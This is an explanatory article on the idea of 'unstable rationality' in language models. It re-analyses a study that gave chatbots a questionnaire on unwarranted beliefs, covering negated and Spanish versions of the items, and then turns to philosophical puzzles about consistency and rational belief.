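# Unstable rationality in language models: contradictory and false answers alongside high test scores

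## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. People ask chatbots what is true and what to do, so it matters whether the answers are correct and consistent with each other. The same model often does well on one measure and badly on another, and researchers have looked for a way to describe that mixture.

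"Unstable rationality" is one such description. Sundaram and Alwar (2024), in *Can a Hallucinating Model help in Reducing Human "Hallucination"?*, a preprint of May 2024, proposed it as an informal notion. Their main interest was practical: they wanted to know whether a chatbot could argue people out of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A debunker with strange views of its own would be a poor choice, so they gave three chatbots a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure such views in people, and reported that the chatbots did better than the average person. They also reported contradictions. The term is their attempt to make sense of both findings together, and the argument behind it runs roughly like this:

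1. Language models contradict themselves. A model may agree with a statement and also agree with its negation.
2. Language models assert falsehoods.
3. Language models nevertheless score above the average person on a psychometric test, meaning a standardised set of questions that psychologists build and check on people to measure a trait or ability.
4. So language models have some rationality, but of a kind that people do not have.
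5. This rationality is easily upset. Negating a statement, or putting it in another language, is enough to do serious damage to it.

Sundaram and Alwar do not conclude from the contradictions and falsehoods that models cannot reason at all, because they take the test score as evidence of "a semblance of rationality that is unlike what humans possess". The word "unstable" comes from classical mechanics. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back when nudged, whereas a pencil balanced on its point is unstable because the slightest push topples it. Both are at rest until pushed, so an observer who never touched them would see no difference in how secure they were. On this analogy, a good test score is like the pencil standing upright.

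Sundaram and Alwar offer conjectures about why models behave this way. The good score may be a by-product of the later stages of training, in which developers try to remove biases and adjust a model to people's ratings of its answers. If so, the improvement would be superficial. They trace the irrational part to the training text. Human beliefs grow out of childhood, culture and emotion, and although a model has none of these, it has learned from the writing of people who do. They say that their claims need more empirical research and that the concept needs a more formal definition.

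### Belief, accuracy and consistency

To say that a model contradicts itself, we need a way to say what it believes. Sundaram and Alwar concede that the word "believe" conflates thought and language, and they call their use of it a philosophical liberty. The word does no harm as a working label for what a model affirms when asked, and using it this way doesn't assume that the model has a mind.

The notation comes from doxastic logic, the logic of belief. Here $p$ stands for any statement, $\neg p$ for its negation, and $Bp$ for "the reasoner believes $p$". The logician Raymond Smullyan used the operator $B$ to define several idealised reasoners, two of which matter here. He placed them on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and his purpose had little to do with psychology. Rapaport, in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1988), reviewed the Smullyan paper that Sundaram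 and Alwar cite, and described it as a search for results about belief that parallel theorems about what mathematical systems cannot prove.

An accurate reasoner believes nothing false. That is, for every statement $p$, if the reasoner believes $p$ ($Bp$), then $p$ is true. A man who is certain that the last train leaves at 11.40, when it leaves at 11.10, fails this standard. His beliefs may still be consistent with one another, since he also plans to leave the house at 11.20.

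A consistent reasoner never believes both a statement and its negation, that is, there is no $p$ for which both $Bp$ and $B\neg p$ hold. A woman who tells her sister that the chemist is open on Sundays, and an hour later tells a neighbour that it is shut on Sundays, is inconsistent if she has learned nothing about the chemist in between. If she has learned something, she may have changed her mind for a good reason. *Forever Undecided* (Smullyan, 1987) uses a stricter definition, in which a reasoner is consistent only if everything he believes, has believed or ever will believe forms a consistent set. Under that definition, even a sensible change of mind would make him inconsistent.

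Every inconsistent reasoner is also inaccurate, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and anyone who believes both believes at least one falsehood. But an inaccurate reasoner can still be consistent, as the example of the man with the wrong train time shows.

Smullyan also defined a "reasoner of type 1", who believes every truth of elementary logic and draws every conclusion that follows from what he believes. If this reasoner believes a single contradiction, he ends up believing every statement. Suppose he believes $p$ and $\neg p$. From $p$ he infers "$p$ or $q$", where $q$ can be any statement, and from "$p$ or $q$" and $\neg p$ he infers $q$. People and language models don't draw every consequence of what they affirm, so they can contradict themselves about dragons and still do arithmetic correctly. A reasoner can therefore be inconsistent in Sundaram and Alwar's sense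 and still be useful.

In the first two steps of their argument, Sundaram and Alwar use these definitions to call models inconsistent because $\exists p: Bp \land B\neg p$ (there is some statement that the model both believes and denies), and inaccurate because $\exists p: \neg p \land Bp$ (there is some false statement that the model believes). Both formulas are very easy to satisfy, since one example is enough. They use the same notation for their conjecture that if the training text contains some statement and its negation, the model will end up believing some statement and its negation. They take people to be mostly consistent, though not accurate, but cite no evidence for this. Their claim that models have a different kind of rationality from people depends quite heavily on this assumption.

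### Why the same model gives different answers

Contradictions of this sort would be puzzling in an ordinary database, which returns the same entry every time. A language model stores no list of answers. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token by a weighted random draw. In the notation of *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), if token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

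$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "agree" with a score of 2 and "disagree" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "agree" about 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the preference to 88%, and raising it to 2 flattens it to 62%. Someone who puts the question once, at temperature 1, will probably hear "agree" and may well write it down as the model's opinion. Someone who puts it ten times has only about a 4% chance of getting the same answer throughout.

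This is why Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave each model every problem ten times, whereas an experimenter would normally ask a person once.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable token and its answers should not vary, but in practice some variation remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from randomness that arises in the implementation. A company that runs a model processes many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly change the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different processors. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these disturbances barely affect tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but they matter for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.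 The model's answer may therefore change between runs when no token is nearly certain.

The model's scores depend on all the text it has received, so a change of wording produces new scores before any random draw takes place. "I believe in vampires" and "I do not believe in vampires" are different inputs to the model. A person who understands the word "not" can work out the second answer from the first, but nothing in the sampling procedure forces the probability of agreeing with one sentence to match the probability of disagreeing with the other. If the two match, it is because the model has learned how negation works. The same applies to translation and to changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the answer options. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, assembled 693 questions from 39 questionnaires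 to test the effects of such changes, including reordered options and negated statements.

A model can give two contradictory answers by chance or because it consistently handles two wordings differently. Asking again many times will produce a spread of answers in the first case and repeat the contradiction in the second. We can't tell from a single pair of answers which cause was responsible.

### What it would be to be rational

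Whether any of this counts as irrational depends on the standard. Most of the experimental work assumes, often without saying so, what the philosopher Edward Stein named the Standard Picture in 1996. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes it as the view that being rational means reasoning in accordance with principles derived from the rules of logic, probability theory and similar formal theories. One such principle is that nobody should think A and B together more likely than A. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and the chance of both rain and a late bus at 40% has broken this principle, and we can tell without knowing what happens tomorrow.

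Samuels and colleagues credit the Standard Picture with several virtues, including that its principles are supposed to apply to every possible thinker. This makes it attractive for studying machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi accordingly apply it to language models unchanged, and count an agent, "human or artificial", as rational if it reasons by the rules of logic and probability.

Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, review objections to the Standard Picture. One is that obeying the rules is not enough for rationality. A man could make all his probabilities fit perfectly with a firm belief that he is Napoleon, and he would still be badly wrong about who he is. Another is that obeying the rules is not always necessary. Newton's theory implied falsehoods about the orbit of Mercury, yet it seems to have been reasonable for a nineteenth-century physicist to go on trusting both the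 theory and the astronomers. Reliabilists, including Bishop, therefore hold that reasoning is rational to the extent that it tends to produce mostly true beliefs. On their view, breaking a rule of logic may be excellent evidence that a method is bad, but it isn't what makes the method bad.

This dispute rests on a distinction between answers that fit one another and answers that fit the world. Coherence is the usual word for how well beliefs, probabilities or choices fit with one another. An examiner can check coherence by comparing the answers, without knowing any facts about the subject, but needs an answer key to check truth. Many people do well by one standard and poorly by the other. The Napoleon man's answers are coherent but false, while a well-read person may give mostly true answers that include a few contradictions. Sundaram and Alwar's argument uses both standards. Their evidence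 of contradiction concerns coherence, while their evidence of falsehood and their questionnaire concern whether answers fit the world, or at least the available evidence. They count a belief as unwarranted if nothing in humanity's collective knowledge supports it, whatever the individual happens to know.

### How a psychometric test works

Much of the argument relies on the Popular Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs Inventory (PEUBI), a questionnaire that Huete-Pérez and colleagues published in 2022. It consists of 36 statements, called items, about the paranormal, pseudoscience and conspiracies. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They are told that there are no right or wrong answers and that they should judge how well each item describes the way they think.

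Agreement with some items, such as "I believe in vampires", indicates an unwarranted belief, while agreement with others, such as "The Loch Ness Monster is just an urban legend", indicates the absence of one. Items of the second kind are reverse-keyed, which means that the scorer reverses the rating before adding it up, so a rating of $x$ on a five-point scale becomes $6 - x$. Test designers mix the two kinds because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. If someone answers 5 to both of these items, the ratings after reversal are 5 and 1, which average 3, so the tendency to agree does not produce a high score for unwarranted belief. A raw rating alone does not show whether an answer is good, since a 5 is a poor answer to the vampire item but a sensible one to the Loch Ness item.

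Researchers can use the same arithmetic to test consistency. If they rewrite an item as its negation, a consistent respondent should reverse the rating, so that a 1 becomes a 5, a 2 becomes a 4, and a 3 stays the same. A respondent who answers 3 to everything therefore passes the test without taking a position on any item.

Psychologists judge test scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the steadiness of the measurement: the same person should get a similar score next month, and items that measure the same thing should give consistent results. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures, in the people who take it. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies several kinds of validity to the answers of language models. Convergent validity requires different measures of one trait to agree, while discriminant validity requires measures of different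 traits not to correlate strongly. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something else, such as later behaviour. *AI Psychometrics* assesses external validity by comparing the psychological model that researchers infer from a machine's answers with the one they infer from people's.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) lists as an open question whether tests that psychologists designed for humans apply to language models. One item on the PEUBI shows why somemight doubt that they do: "I try not to open an umbrella indoors because it brings bad luck." A person who agrees is reporting a habit, from which a psychologist can infer a superstition. A language model has never held an umbrella, so if its agreement is evidence of anything, it is evidence of something other than a habit.

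## The questionnaire experiment behind the term

### The inventory

The PEUBI comes from Spain, where psychologists had few tested questionnaires about unwarranted beliefs. Huete‐Pérez, Morales‐Vives and colleagues (2022), in *Popular epistemically unwarranted beliefs inventory (PEUBI)*, gave a preliminary version to 1,460 people and used factor analysis to arrive at the final 36 items. Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. If people who avoid ladders also tend to worry about broken mirrors, the two items probably have something in common, which analysts call a factor. The PEUBI has five factors: superstitions, occultism and pseudoscience, traditional religion, extraordinary life forms (such as vampires and the Yeti), and conspiracy theories.

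The PEUBI is a respectable instrument by the usual standards of psychology. Internal consistency, which measures how well the items within a factor agree with each other, was between .85 and .97, where 1 would be perfect. When people took the test twice, their two sets of scores correlated at between .75 and .93. Social desirability, the tendency to give whichever answer makes one look good, had little effect on the items. Men, older people, atheists and people from the pure sciences and technology had lower levels of unwarranted belief. Huete‐Pérez and colleagues concluded that the PEUBI is valid and reliable for Spanish adults, which does not establish that it measures anything in a chatbot.

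The inventory counts religious belief as unwarranted, along with belief in vampires. Many people would object to this classification, and it affects the results below because two of the chatbots took no side on any of the religious items.

### What Sundaram and Alwar did

Sundaram and Alwar chose the PEUBI because it was freely available and covered a wide range of beliefs. They had no firm prediction about whether a model would share the odd beliefs of the people whose writing it had learned from.

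The researchers gave the questionnaire to the chat versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to Google's Gemini. Newer models have long since replaced all three. Each model received the same instructions as human respondents, with no extra guidance and default settings, and answered once. The instructions introduce "a set of statements", so each model probably received all the items together. If so, its earlier answers were part of the input for its later ones.

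Sundaram and Alwar did two further runs to test how steady the answers were. In one, they replaced the statements with their negations, reasoning that a consistent respondent would flip the ratings. In the other, they gave ChatGPT the questionnaire in Spanish, arguing that a model with real knowledge behind its answers should perform equally well in any language. The English answers they print for comparison are identical to those of GPT-3.5, so "ChatGPT" here evidently means that model.

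The researchers described GPT-3.5 as conservative and inconsistent, and GPT-4 as tending towards the extremes of the scale. Gemini gave more information and named the type of unwarranted belief in question. They judged that all three models did reasonably better than the average person. The models did not consistently reverse their ratings when a statement was negated, so the researchers inferred that they do not handle negation properly. The models also gave more noncommittal answers in Spanish, which the researchers took as another sign of inconsistency.

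### Scoring the published answers

Sundaram and Alwar print every model's rating of every item, beside the average human rating, but no totals. A reader can calculate the totals by first reversing the ratings of the twelve sceptical statements, which include "Nobody can see the future" and the claims that dragons and unicorns exist only in fantasies and that graphology has no scientific basis. After reversal, 1 means complete rejection of unwarranted beliefs and 5 means complete acceptance.

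The table gives the means that result from this calculation.

| Group of statements | Items | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstitions | 7 | 1.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.00 |
| Occultism and pseudoscience | 11 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.73 |
| Traditional religion | 6 | 1.78 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Extraordinary life forms | 6 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Conspiracy theories | 6 | 3.20 | 2.33 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
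| All statements | 36 | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.69 | 3.50 |

By the results as printed, all three models hold more unwarranted beliefs than the average person, which is the opposite of what Sundaram and Alwar reported. GPT-4 also did worse than a respondent who took no position, who would score 3.00 by answering 3 to everything.

The calculation depends on having picked the right twelve items, which were chosen by their wording, but the choice can be checked against student data. In *Individual differences in associative/semantic priming*, Huete-Pérez, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave the PEUBI to 98 psychology students in Tarragona and published the average total for each factor, with the necessary items reversed. The students averaged 10.55 points for extraordinary life forms. The human column in Sundaram and Alwar's table gives 10.14 with the three sceptical items reversed, and 17.58 without.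 The students averaged 85.0 points over the whole questionnaire, or 2.36 per item, against 79.3 points in the re-scored human column. The grouping of items into factors is also inferred from their wording, but it fits the student data. Someone who rejects everything scores one point per item, and the lowest student totals were 7 for superstitions, 11 for occultism and pseudoscience, and 6 each for religion and life forms, which are exactly the numbers of items in the table.

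The standard deviation of the students' overall totals is about 21 points, calculated from the spread of each factor and the correlations between factors. Gemini's total of 91 and GPT-3.5's total of 97 would therefore have been quite ordinary in that class, while GPT-4's total of 126 would have been nearly two standard deviations above the average. The published figures show that Gemini and GPT-3.5 lacked the overall advantage over people that the argument depends on, but not that they were especially credulous.

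Sundaram and Alwar don't describe how they compared the scores, so it is unclear how they reached a different conclusion. All three models do come out ahead of people if the raw ratings are averaged without reversing any and a higher number is treated as better. The averages are then 2.72 for people, 2.75 for GPT-3.5, 3.08 for Gemini and 4.83 for GPT-4. However, this rule would also give a respondent a better score for believing in vampires. Sundaram and Alwar may have used it, but that is a guess. They may instead have judged the answers informally, with the models' explanations in front of them.

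### Neutral answers and conspiracy theories

The best defence of the original conclusion is that, with neutral answers excluded, the models were on average somewhat more sceptical than people. Gemini gave a 3 to 19 of the 36 items and GPT-3.5 gave a 3 to 20. The PEUBI scores a 3 as halfway to belief, which may be fair for a person who is unsure whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. A chatbot's 3 might instead reflect a lack of personal beliefs or an attempt to avoid giving offence. On the 17 items where Gemini took a side, it averaged 2.00, while people averaged 2.34 on the same items. On the 16 items where GPT-3.5 took a side, it averaged 2.31 and people averaged 2.45.

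That counts in the models' favour, but it changes the claim. A respondent who can skip the difficult questions hasn't outscored one who had to answer them all, and some of the skipped questions were easy. Both models gave a 3 to "I believe in vampires" and to the statement that some human beings have alien implants. The religious items don't account for the result either. With those six items removed, people average 2.29, Gemini 2.43 and GPT-3.5 2.63.

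Gemini and GPT-3.5 did outperform people by a wide margin on conspiracy theories. GPT-3.5 fully disagreed that powerful people plotted the economic crisis, that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer, that the United States government knew in advance about the September 11 attacks, and that Google and the CIA cooperate to control internet users. People's answers to all four were close to the middle of the scale. GPT-3.5's only neutral answer in this group was to a much vaguer statement, that the official version given by the authorities tends to conceal the truth.

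Later work on other models found a similar split between specific theories and general suspicion. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, combined four questionnaires on conspiracy belief into a set of 126 statements and gave them one at a time to Gemma 3, Qwen3, Mistral Small and a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.2 for statements about UFOs, but 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence. Corso and colleagues speculate that training addresses specific, explicit beliefs more than a generally conspiratorial outlook, which is harder to target.

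Corso and colleagues also compared the models with published human averages for five statements. The models agreed less than people did that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions (3.0 against 3.62), but agreed more that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities (3.8 against 2.88). Across all five statements, the averages are almost equal, at 3.5 for the models and 3.4 for people. The comparison is rough, because the model figures appear to be averages for whole groups of statements, and Corso and colleagues call it descriptive. Still, it gives no reason to think that GPT-3.5 and Gemini's advantage on six items reflects a general resistance to conspiratorial thinking. Agreeing with some of the vaguer statements may not be a mistake, since governments do keep secrets.

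### GPT-4's column of fives

GPT-4's ratings are strange. It gave a 5 to 34 of the 36 items, a 3 to the plot behind the economic crisis and a 1 to the hidden cancer cure. If 5 means full agreement, the ratings indicate belief in vampires, alien implants and the luck of the bridal bouquet, but also that the Loch Ness Monster is just an urban legend. They are contradictory even without the negated questionnaire, because GPT-4 gave a 5 to both "It is possible to contact the dead with the help of a medium" and "It is impossible for a dead relative to communicate with us".

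Psychologists call the habit of agreeing with any statement acquiescence bias. Reversing some of the items cancels it out completely only if half are reversed, and the PEUBI reverses 12 of its 36. A respondent who answered 5 to everything would therefore score 3.67, not far from GPT-4's 3.50. The imbalance within factors explains the odd result for occultism and pseudoscience, where GPT-4 appears far more sceptical than people. Nine of those eleven items are sceptical statements, so a habit of agreeing is scored as scepticism. On superstitions, where no item is reversed, GPT-4's total of 35 is higher than that of any of the 98 students in Tarragona.

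*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, including GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Braun asked questions about legal texts in two forms. The neutral form offered two options, and the other form asked whether the model agreed with one of them. An acquiescent respondent would choose that option more often when asked if it agreed, but in English all five models chose it less often. GPT-4o rejected it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form and 1,977 times when asked if it agreed.

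Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it implies. His figures fit better with a lean towards rejecting the option offered. When he asked GPT-4o whether it disagreed with the option, it would have had to answer "no" 2,129 times to be consistent with its neutral answers, but it did so only 1,476 times. Under either interpretation, he found no general tendency to agree. Legal classification is very different from answering questions about vampires, and GPT-4o is a different model, so his results don't rule out acquiescence in GPT-4. But they make a nearly unbroken column of fives look less typical.

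The other possibility is that GPT-4's column uses a different key from the rest of the table. If its answers were recorded on a reversed scale, where 5 means full disagreement, its mean becomes 2.50. That is still worse than the human mean, and GPT-4 would have firmly agreed that a cancer cure is being hidden. If a 5 instead means a sceptical answer, however the statement was worded, the mean falls to 1.17, far better than the human mean. The original conclusion would then hold for one of the three models.

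Sundaram and Alwar write that GPT-4 "tends to argue towards the premise", which sounds like agreement with whatever the statement says, and that it rejected conspiracy theories more strongly than cultural beliefs. Its only two ratings below 5 are for conspiracy theories. Both remarks fit the ordinary key, though they make the favourable verdict on GPT-4 harder to understand. The published figures can't settle the question, so it would be unwise to base any claim about GPT-4's rationality on this column.

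### The negated statements

For the negation run, the appendix gives each model a "True" column and a "Neg" column, which should hold its ratings of the original statements and of their negations. The two columns are identical for all three models, apart from one blank cell. Taken literally, this would mean that no model ever changed its rating when a statement was negated. Sundaram and Alwar cannot have meant that, because they say that GPT-4 contradicts itself but "negates strongly", flipping between 1 and 5.

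The most likely explanation is that both columns hold ratings of the negated statements, and that the main table holds the ratings of the originals. This is an inference, but it fits the paper's description of GPT-4 well. If it is right, comparing the main table with the appendix shows that GPT-4 exactly reversed its rating on 25 of the 36 items. On the economic crisis, it moved from 3 to 4 when it should have stayed at 3. It rated both the statement and its negation 5 on the remaining ten, which include the claims about Kennedy's assassination, the September 11 attacks, Google and the CIA, and the Yeti.

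The true number of full contradictions may be smaller than ten. The appendix gives item numbers and ratings but not the wording of the negated statements, which affects whether two answers conflict. One of the ten statements is that some human beings have alien implants. Its negation is that no human being has one. Simply inserting "not" would instead give "some human beings do not have alien implants", and a person could sensibly agree with that while also believing that others do have them. Four more of the ten already contain a negative expression such as "I doubt" or "impossible", so their negations may have been double negatives, which confuse people too. And if GPT-4's column in the main table records scepticism rather than agreement, a five for a statement and a five for its negation do not contradict each other.

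The results differ for the other two models. GPT-3.5 reversed its rating exactly on 15 items, but on ten of those it gave the neutral answer, 3, both times. On seven items it disagreed with both the statement and its negation. Gemini reversed exactly on 13 items, seven of them by answering 3 twice, and it rejected both versions of only one statement, the one about alternative therapies. Most of its failures were changes between a neutral answer and a committed one. For example, it was neutral on the original statement about vampires but agreed fully with the negated one. This is inconsistent, but it is a much milder fault than endorsing two opposite claims.

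If the inference is right, all three models count as inconsistent on a generous reading of Sundaram and Alwar's definition, since one pair of clashing answers is enough. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the clash consists of two rejections, which count only if we treat rejecting a statement as believing its negation. Each model saw each version only once, so some of the clashes may have been chance variation that would also have appeared if the same statement had been repeated. No people rated the negated statements, so the study can't show whether models reverse their answers less reliably than people do.

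### The Spanish run

Sundaram and Alwar present the Spanish run under the heading of low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from. Spanish is a poor example because it is one of the most widely written languages in the world. The questionnaire was also developed in Spain, so the Spanish wording is presumably the original.

ChatGPT changed its rating on 13 of the 36 items. The published tables list its Spanish answers twice, once as numbers and once in words, and the two versions differ on the statement that dragons and unicorns exist only in fantasies. The number is 1, which means full disagreement, but the answer in words is full agreement. The latter is more plausible, and the mismatch shows that the tables contain at least one transcription error.

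With the number as printed, the Spanish total is 97 points, the same as the English total. With the correction it is 93, indicating slightly fewer unwarranted beliefs in Spanish than in English. Individual answers changed in both directions, and the changes largely cancelled out. In Spanish, ChatGPT agreed that human beings are not an alien experiment, although it had fully disagreed in English, and it was more sceptical about premonitions and the Loch Ness Monster. But it moved from full disagreement to neutrality on the statements about the economic crisis, the September 11 attacks, and Google and the CIA. It also reported, in Spanish only, that it avoids opening umbrellas indoors.

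Sundaram and Alwar claim that a change of language significantly damages the rationality they had observed. Their figures support only the weaker claim that it changes many of the answers. Their pencil analogy implies that the overall score should have collapsed, but it hardly changed. Even the changes in individual answers may not be due to language, because they didn't repeat the questionnaire in English to see how many answers would change anyway. The increase in neutral answers that they noticed was small, from 20 to 23.

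The one sign of damage is on the conspiracy items, where ChatGPT's mean rose from 1.50 in English to 2.67 in Spanish. This was the only group of statements on which it had clearly outperformed people, and in Spanish it lost more than half of that lead. Six items and one run in each language are thin evidence, but this result is the best starting point for defending the original claim. A steady total also does little to reassure a user, who asks about one theory at a time and would get a firmer answer about September 11 in English than in Spanish.

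By contrast, Corso and colleagues moved scores in one direction by adding a list of conspiratorial beliefs to the instructions. The average rating rose above 4.5 for all five groups of conspiracy items, while two sets of control items barely changed. They regard adopting supplied beliefs as ordinary instruction-following, but they worry that the models did so without the refusals that other harmful requests provoke. A translation supplies no such beliefs, so it should not change the answers.

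### The chatbot as a debunker

To illustrate the debunking chatbot that had motivated their study, Sundaram and Alwar also asked GPT-4 to write sample conversations between the chatbot and someone who believes that powerful people plotted the economic crisis. GPT-4 wrote both sides, and they acknowledge that the imaginary believer was persuaded more easily than a real person might be.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with real believers. The participants were American adults who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people), and each experiment ran within eleven days of the event. Some participants talked to a model instructed to reduce their belief, some talked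 to a model about an irrelevant topic, and some read a list of known facts. In both experiments, belief in the participant's own theory, measured from 0 to 100, was about 7 points lower after the debunking conversation than after the irrelevant one. It was also lower than after reading the list of facts, by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other.

About a month after the Kirk experiment, participants who had the debunking conversation were no less inclined than the others to believe in a conspiracy behind a more recent church shooting, but they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

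Costello and colleagues told the model which side to argue, so its success depended on producing persuasive replies for that side, not on how it would have answered a questionnaire. Sundaram and Alwar had worried that a debunker with unstable views would need careful supervision. They may well be right, but a chatbot can evidently talk some people out of a conspiracy theory even if it wouldn't score higher than they would on the PEUBI.

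## What the definition captures and what it lets through

The chatbots' answers do not show the overall advantage over people that Sundaram and Alwar reported, but the other two parts of their case still hold. On a generous reading, the chatbots contradicted themselves, and some of their answers were false. How serious this is depends on what counts as inconsistent or inaccurate, and very little is needed to meet either definition.

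### Two formulas that nearly everyone satisfies

Sundaram and Alwar accuse language models of inconsistency, $\exists p\,(Bp \land B\neg p)$, and inaccuracy, $\exists p\,(\neg p \land Bp)$. One example is enough to prove either. Because every inconsistent reasoner is also inaccurate, a researcher who has found a contradiction in a model's beliefs adds nothing by calling the model inaccurate. But she can count contradictions to get a minimum number of false beliefs. If a model affirms ten statements and their negations, it has at least ten false beliefs. She knows this without an answer key, although she doesn't know which belief in each pair is false.

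Suppose a well-read woman holds 10,000 beliefs, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, and her errors are independent. The chance that all her beliefs are true is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. By the formula, she is almost certainly an inaccurate reasoner, as is a man who is wrong about half of what he believes. The inconsistency formula is no more discriminating, since a single inconsistency among thousands of beliefs satisfies it.

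This is a problem for Sundaram and Alwar because they describe the rationality of models as unlike human rationality. Their formulas can distinguish the two only if at least one formula is not true of people.

### Whether people believe contradictions

Everyone accepts that people are sometimes inaccurate, so whether the definition also applies to them depends on whether they are consistent. Sundaram and Alwar write that "most humans are consistent reasoners". Read strictly, this means that most people hold no two beliefs that contradict each other, which is hard to believe. A more charitable reading is that people seldom believe a direct contradiction, and psychologists have some evidence about that.

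An influential study of conspiracy theories seemed to count against even the charitable reading. In *Dead and alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with several theories about Princess Diana's death on a scale from 1 to 7. The more students agreed that Diana had faked her death, the more they tended to agree that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her, with a correlation of .25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement with two rival murder theories, one blaming the business enemies and the other a rogue cell of the secret service, correlated at .61.

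In a second study, with 102 students, agreement that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound correlated at .21 with agreement that he was still alive. The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for belief in a cover-up. Wood and colleagues inferred that people who are generally convinced the authorities are lying find any theory that opposes the official story somewhat more believable, even when those theories contradict each other.

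A correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not whether anyone agrees with both statements. The average rating for the theory that Diana faked her death was 1.52 out of 7. If most students in a class rate both theories 1, a student who rates both 2 contributes to a positive correlation while still rejecting both theories.

Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, suspected that this explained most of the correlation. They ran four studies in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, with 7,641 adults and 28 pairs of rival theories, and asked participants whether they believed the official account of each event. Across all participants, agreement with one theory correlated with agreement with its rival at .40, so the original finding held up. The correlation was .43 among people who believed the official account, but −.13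 among people who rejected it, who are the ones likely to believe both conspiracy theories. In that second group it fell to −.25 for pairs that would require somebody to be both dead and alive. The positive correlation came mostly from people who believed neither theory, and they can be consistent in rejecting both. For example, they may believe that Diana died in a car accident.

In their reanalysis, Van Prooijen and colleagues still found a small proportion of participants who believed both theories in a pair. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, agreement that the climate is changing for non-human reasons correlated at .33 with agreement that it isn't changing at all. The charitable version of Sundaram and Alwar's premise therefore looks sound for blatant contradictions but less secure for subtler ones, which people may not notice.

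Wood and colleagues' Diana study also included a statement close to a negated item, that her death was an accident. Its ratings correlated at −.75 with ratings of the rogue-cell theory, so students who agreed more with one tended to agree less with the other, as they should. This is the closest either paper comes to Sundaram and Alwar's negated questionnaire, but it doesn't give a contradiction rate to compare with the chatbots'.

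In scoring the chatbots, rejecting two rival theories should not count as a mistake, since both may be false. But if a chatbot firmly rejects both a statement and its exact negation, as GPT-3.5 apparently did on several items, one of those answers must be wrong, because one of the two statements has to be true.

### When inconsistency is reasonable

We have so far assumed that a rational person would avoid inconsistency. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives a reason to doubt this. An author writes a book containing the statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and admits in the preface, that this one contains a mistake somewhere, which means he believes $\neg(s_1 \land \dots \land s_n)$. His beliefs cannot all be true, yet it seems reasonable for him to hold them, because he is only learning from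 experience.

Oddly enough, this author does not satisfy the inconsistency formula as it stands. The formula requires a single statement that he both believes and denies. He denies the conjunction of everything in his book, but what he believes is each statement separately. To convict him we need a further principle, which philosophers call agglomeration:

$$(Bp \land Bq) \to B(p \land q).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes Henry Kyburg's 1961 argument against this principle. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 99%, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that one of them will win. Agglomeration would combine these beliefs into a contradiction. Kyburg kept the 99% rule and rejected agglomeration.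 In his view, it is irrational to believe a statement that cannot be true, but it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true.

A gambling example shows why someone might even prefer such a collection. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, borrows it from the philosopher Richard Foley. There are ten cups on a table, and you know that exactly nine of them cover a pea. You must say "pea" or "no pea" for each cup, winning a dollar for every right answer and losing a dollar for every wrong one. If you say "pea" ten times, you are certain to get nine right and one wrong and win $8, though your answers contradict what you know about the cups. To be consistent, you would have to pick one cup as the empty one. One time in ten you would be right and win $10, but otherwise you would make two mistakes and win $6. That averages $6.40 a game, $1.60 less than you would win by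 saying "pea" every time.

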